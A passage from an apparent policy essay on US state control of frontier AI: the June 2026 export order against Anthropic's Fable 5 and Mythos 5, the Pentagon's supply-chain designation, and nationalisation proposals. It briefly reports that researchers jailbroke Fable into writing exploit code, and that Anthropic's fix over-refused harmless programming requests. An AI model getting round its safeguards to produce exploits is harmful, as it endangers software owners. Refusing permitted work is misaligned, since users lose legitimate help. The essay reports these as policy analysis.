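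The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Blocking the export of a model's weights achieves little when foreigners can download a better model. But a Chinese developer could therefore exempt closed American models by releasing the weights of a more powerful one. Officials would have had to decide how to measure a model's power, and training compute was already becoming a poor guide to it.

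Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The decision removed the only category for AI weights on the export-control list, so Commerce had no ready-made way to control a model when it wanted to a year later.

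### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios reported, according to 9to5Mac, that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

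Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

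The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the faults in it.

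Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese company's model, Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can easily check it. If it is right, the order removed one of at least nine models that could do what worried the government.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he listed them in an annex to his letter and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access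 to important new models and a share of its computing power for testing.

The annex is the closest the United States has come to state custody of an AI model. Anthropic kept the weights and ran the model, but officials chose by name who could use it. At about the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, after a request rather than an order. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, who did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

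### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department can impose a new licence requirement on a company through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

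Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the order might have controlled: the model's weights, its answers, and all foreign access to it. Weights fit export law best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. An answer might count as controlled technology if it helped somebody build a cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign access goes furthest, and is justified only if the model's filters can't reliably block such answers.

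He thought the legal basis was at least plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the letter's text and is more doubtful. Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet he restricted every foreign national and did not explain the connection to military intelligence. He did not mention hacking either, so a reader of the letter would have misidentified the danger the government feared.

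The essay's main objection is that someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. Under the export rules, a company exports a controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States only if it "releases" the technology to them, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its outputs, but the rules allow companies to give foreigners in the United States object code, even though people can, with difficulty, work out source code from it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

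A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Because Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The company would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation bars Claude from Pentagon contracts and from contractors' work on them, but Anthropic can still sell it to everyone else.

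Courts have split on whether the designation was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one of the laws, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking to work with the company, which made no sense if it really feared sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Claude had refused some requests and might refuse others during a military operation, even without any bad motive on Anthropic's part.

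The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Almost every AI supplier can influence its own models in this way. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

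In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The surviving designation stands unless the court agrees to a rehearing and reverses the ruling.

If the state had its own copy of the weights, it would automatically win this kind of dispute, because the army could run the model without accepting the company's terms and could fine-tune it to stop refusing. People who worry about a company vetoing military operations will see that as an advantage of custody, while those who worry about mass surveillance will see it as the main objection.

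### What each proposal would take

Proposals for state control can mean a claim on a company's profits, a veto over its releases or possession of its weights. A claim on profits lets the state share money with people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't let the state stop anyone from building a pathogen. A veto lets the state block the release of models that customers could misuse. Only possession lets the state itself guard the weights against theft, though it could also require the company to guard them better.

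#### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not keep the weights and research secrets from Chinese spies, and could not be trusted to command such a powerful system. He did not necessarily expect a formal takeover, since companies might join more or less voluntarily, as defence contractors do. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

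The project would control research and training as well as finished weights, so it would include internal models that a veto over releases would not cover. It mainly addresses theft and the race with China. It would do less about loss of control, because the same researchers would be building the same systems, possibly more hurriedly, though with guards and a clearer chain of command.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies. But he argues that nationalisation has already begun if the word includes subsidies, export controls, equity stakes and dependence on government contracts. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because it would also count most American farms as nationalised.

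#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could not deploy such a model without taking part, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would not nationalise anything, although some readers took it for a nationalisation bill.

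The bill would require the programme to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of them. Developing the options would fall to the Energy Department, which inherited the nuclear weapons programme from the Atomic Energy Commission.

A less noticed provision, with a more immediate effect, would let the department demand a developer's code, training data and weights for testing. The state could then run the model, but the company would keep its own copy, and the state would have no control over who else ran it. A second copy would also increase the risk of theft.

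#### Sanders' public stake

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders announced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the largest AI companies. *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, an article by Brown that strongly opposes the plan, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax that companies would pay in stock. A federal fund would hold the shares, have board seats and votes, and make payments to the public.

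A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million for the fund to own half of it. If the law required new shares equal to only 50 per cent of the existing ones, the fund would receive 50 million out of 150 million, or a third. Even with exactly half, the fund could block a decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone.

The fund's votes may also give it less control than they seem to. Anthropic, for example, set up a trust in 2023 with the power to choose most of its directors, so the fund might own half the company and still not control the board unless the law overrode that arrangement. The plan also would not move the weights. It is a sensible response to the fear that a few shareholders will keep most of the wealth from AI, but a weak defense against cyberattack, because shareholders rarely hear about a security problem in time to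 vote on it.

#### Jayapal's charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published a framework for a *National AI Charter Act* on 1 October 2026. The act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest.

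High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, but the state would not keep the models. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Company boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The government's powers address misuse and some loss-of-control risks, and the ownership rules address concentrated private power.

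The framework does not define "AI company". The $1 billion threshold determines only who grants a company's charter, not whether it needs one. A two-person start-up that sells a chatbot would need a charter, and so might an email company that trained its spam filter on labelled mail. Chartered companies could not take part in search, social media, banking or retail. If a bank that built its own credit-scoring model counted as an AI company, it would have to give up either the model or its banking business. Jayapal surely doesn't intend that, but the framework needs a definition that rules it out.

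Congress has chartered companies before, and the history is discouraging. After Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States' charter, the renewal became the main issue of the 1832 presidential election. A vote on OpenAI's charter could easily turn into a vote on its chief executive's politics.

#### Ackerman's seizure

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman, who writes about national security, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He is worried about people's jobs and freedom as well as their lives. When readers thought he wanted a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested the Defense Production Act as the means.

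The Defense Production Act would not authorize a seizure. As passed in 1950, it let the president requisition property with compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new seizure law, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay the owners, and a judge would probably set the amount higher than the "$20 and bus fare" in Ackerman's subtitle.

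Seizure is the most complete response to the power of AI executives because it would give the state the profits, the veto and the weights. It is an odd proposal from Ackerman, who objects to the industry "embedding itself within the Security State", because the security state would probably use whatever the government seized.

| Proposal | What the state would take | Who would hold the weights | Threat it answers best |
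|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Direction of the leading research and training | The project, at secure sites | Theft and a foreign lead |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing, and materials on request | The company, and possibly the Energy Department | Misuse after release |
| Sanders' stake | Half the shares, with votes and board seats | The company | Concentrated wealth |
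| Jayapal's charters | Permission to operate and to release | The company | Misuse and concentrated private power |
| Ackerman's seizure | The whole company | The state | Private control of a dangerous technology |

### The case for taking control

Ivo Daalder's comparison with nuclear weapons is one argument for state ownership. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a more hard-headed one during the Pentagon dispute. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every reason to destroy it. Amodei makes the nuclear comparison himself, so in Thompson's view he should expect similar treatment. Thompson also points out that Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected.

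Thompson admits that present models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the army. His argument is therefore about the future, and he predicts what a state would do more than he shows what it should do. The argument works best against a company that wants a say in how the military uses its products. The Pentagon could also deal with such a company by buying from another supplier, as it did when it turned to OpenAI.

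### Thierer, Sacks and Amodei against state ownership

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that companies discover which ideas work by competing, and that officials would instead choose which firms and technical designs to support on political grounds. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

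This is a strong argument against a single government project, which might commit everyone to one mistaken approach. It has less force against a small non-voting stake, because the company's managers would still choose what to build. It also applies little to custody of one dangerous model, as long as competitors remain free to develop others. But if the state took each company's best model as soon as it was finished, few investors would pay for the next one.

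Kalash supports limited public stakes but sees a different problem with them. A government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion, and one with the 50 per cent stake Sanders proposes would lose $50 billion. Kalash would put any stake in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Sanders wants voting rights so that the public can block harmful decisions, so this arrangement would remove the only part of his plan that concerns safety.

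Sacks has argued since 2025 that competition between several leading developers protects the public, and that a government using AI to watch and control people is a more realistic danger than a machine that escapes. Brown similarly argues that a company can refuse to build a surveillance tool, and a rival can build something better, but a government can order everyone to comply. A federal judge's finding in 2026 that the Pentagon had retaliated against a critic gives this fear some support. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Sacks nevertheless defended the June order as a reluctant last resort, so he evidently accepts that the state must sometimes intervene.

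Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed regulating developers by their research spending, bases his objection on private property. He agrees that a company probably shouldn't set military policy through a contract, but thinks the Pentagon should have simply cancelled the contract. He argues that by threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else, the Pentagon told investors that their property was safe only while the government had no use for it.

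Amodei is less hostile to state power than Thierer. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that Amodei is uneasy about private control but would prefer joint governance to control by the government alone. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei accepted that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, but he wanted protection against political favouritism. Such a veto would leave him in charge of Anthropic, which is a reason to be suspicious of his preference for it. His conditions are still reasonable, and the June letter met none of them.

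Supporters of state control reply that the public already sets terms for dangerous industries. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission who endorsed Jayapal's framework, cites banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Regulators oversee all of these under published rules, but most remain privately owned, so the examples support charters better than seizure.

A better safeguard against abuse would be to separate the body that holds model weights from the agencies that use them. A civilian body like the Atomic Energy Commission could hold the weights but be barred from running them for the police or the military without a court's approval. This would make abuse harder, but a president could probably get around it within a few years by appointing loyal commissioners.

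### Copies, staff and foreign models

Even a well-designed custodian would have to find every copy of the weights. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so officials might have to secure several companies' data centres on the same day.

The state could in principle keep a model in one guarded building and let customers send their questions there. For a model with 100 billion weights, a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If 100 million people each asked ten questions a day, the building would need

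10⁸ × 10 × 2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

Chips usually run well below their top speed when generating answers. At a tenth of its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so 23,000 of them would be enough. They would draw roughly 30 megawatts, which one site could manage. But a reasoning model might generate 10,000 tokens for each answer, which would take 230,000 chips and nearly 300 megawatts. The state would then probably need several sites, each with its own copy of the model to protect. Customers could still use the answers to distil a model of their own.

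Staff are harder for a state to control than model weights. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could bar the researchers who know how to fix a model, and would make it difficult for American companies to recruit abroad. Lutnick had to readmit Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks. A custody law could give foreign staff security clearances, but that takes months, and some would not qualify.

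Many employees also hold a large part of their pay in shares. Sanders' plan would halve their stake in the company, and Ackerman's would eliminate it, which would make them easier for foreign competitors to recruit. A secrecy agreement can stop a researcher from publishing what she saw, but she would still know how to train a model. She would need many chips to use that knowledge, so export controls on chips would do more to keep it from spreading than securing the existing weights.

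Other countries would keep training models whatever Washington did with American ones. The June order may have encouraged them. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated that their access depended on decisions in Washington, and Kalash says Europe, India and the Gulf states are paying for their own AI capacity. European customers who lost access to Fable could also switch to a Chinese model the same day.

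Custody could give a state a head start, probably of a few months if open-weight models continue to lag as they have recently. The arrangement of 26 June shows how a state might use that time, because banks and software companies with Mythos 5 could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything as good. The suspension of Fable was a much worse use of state power, because network defenders lost the model while attackers could probably get the same help elsewhere.
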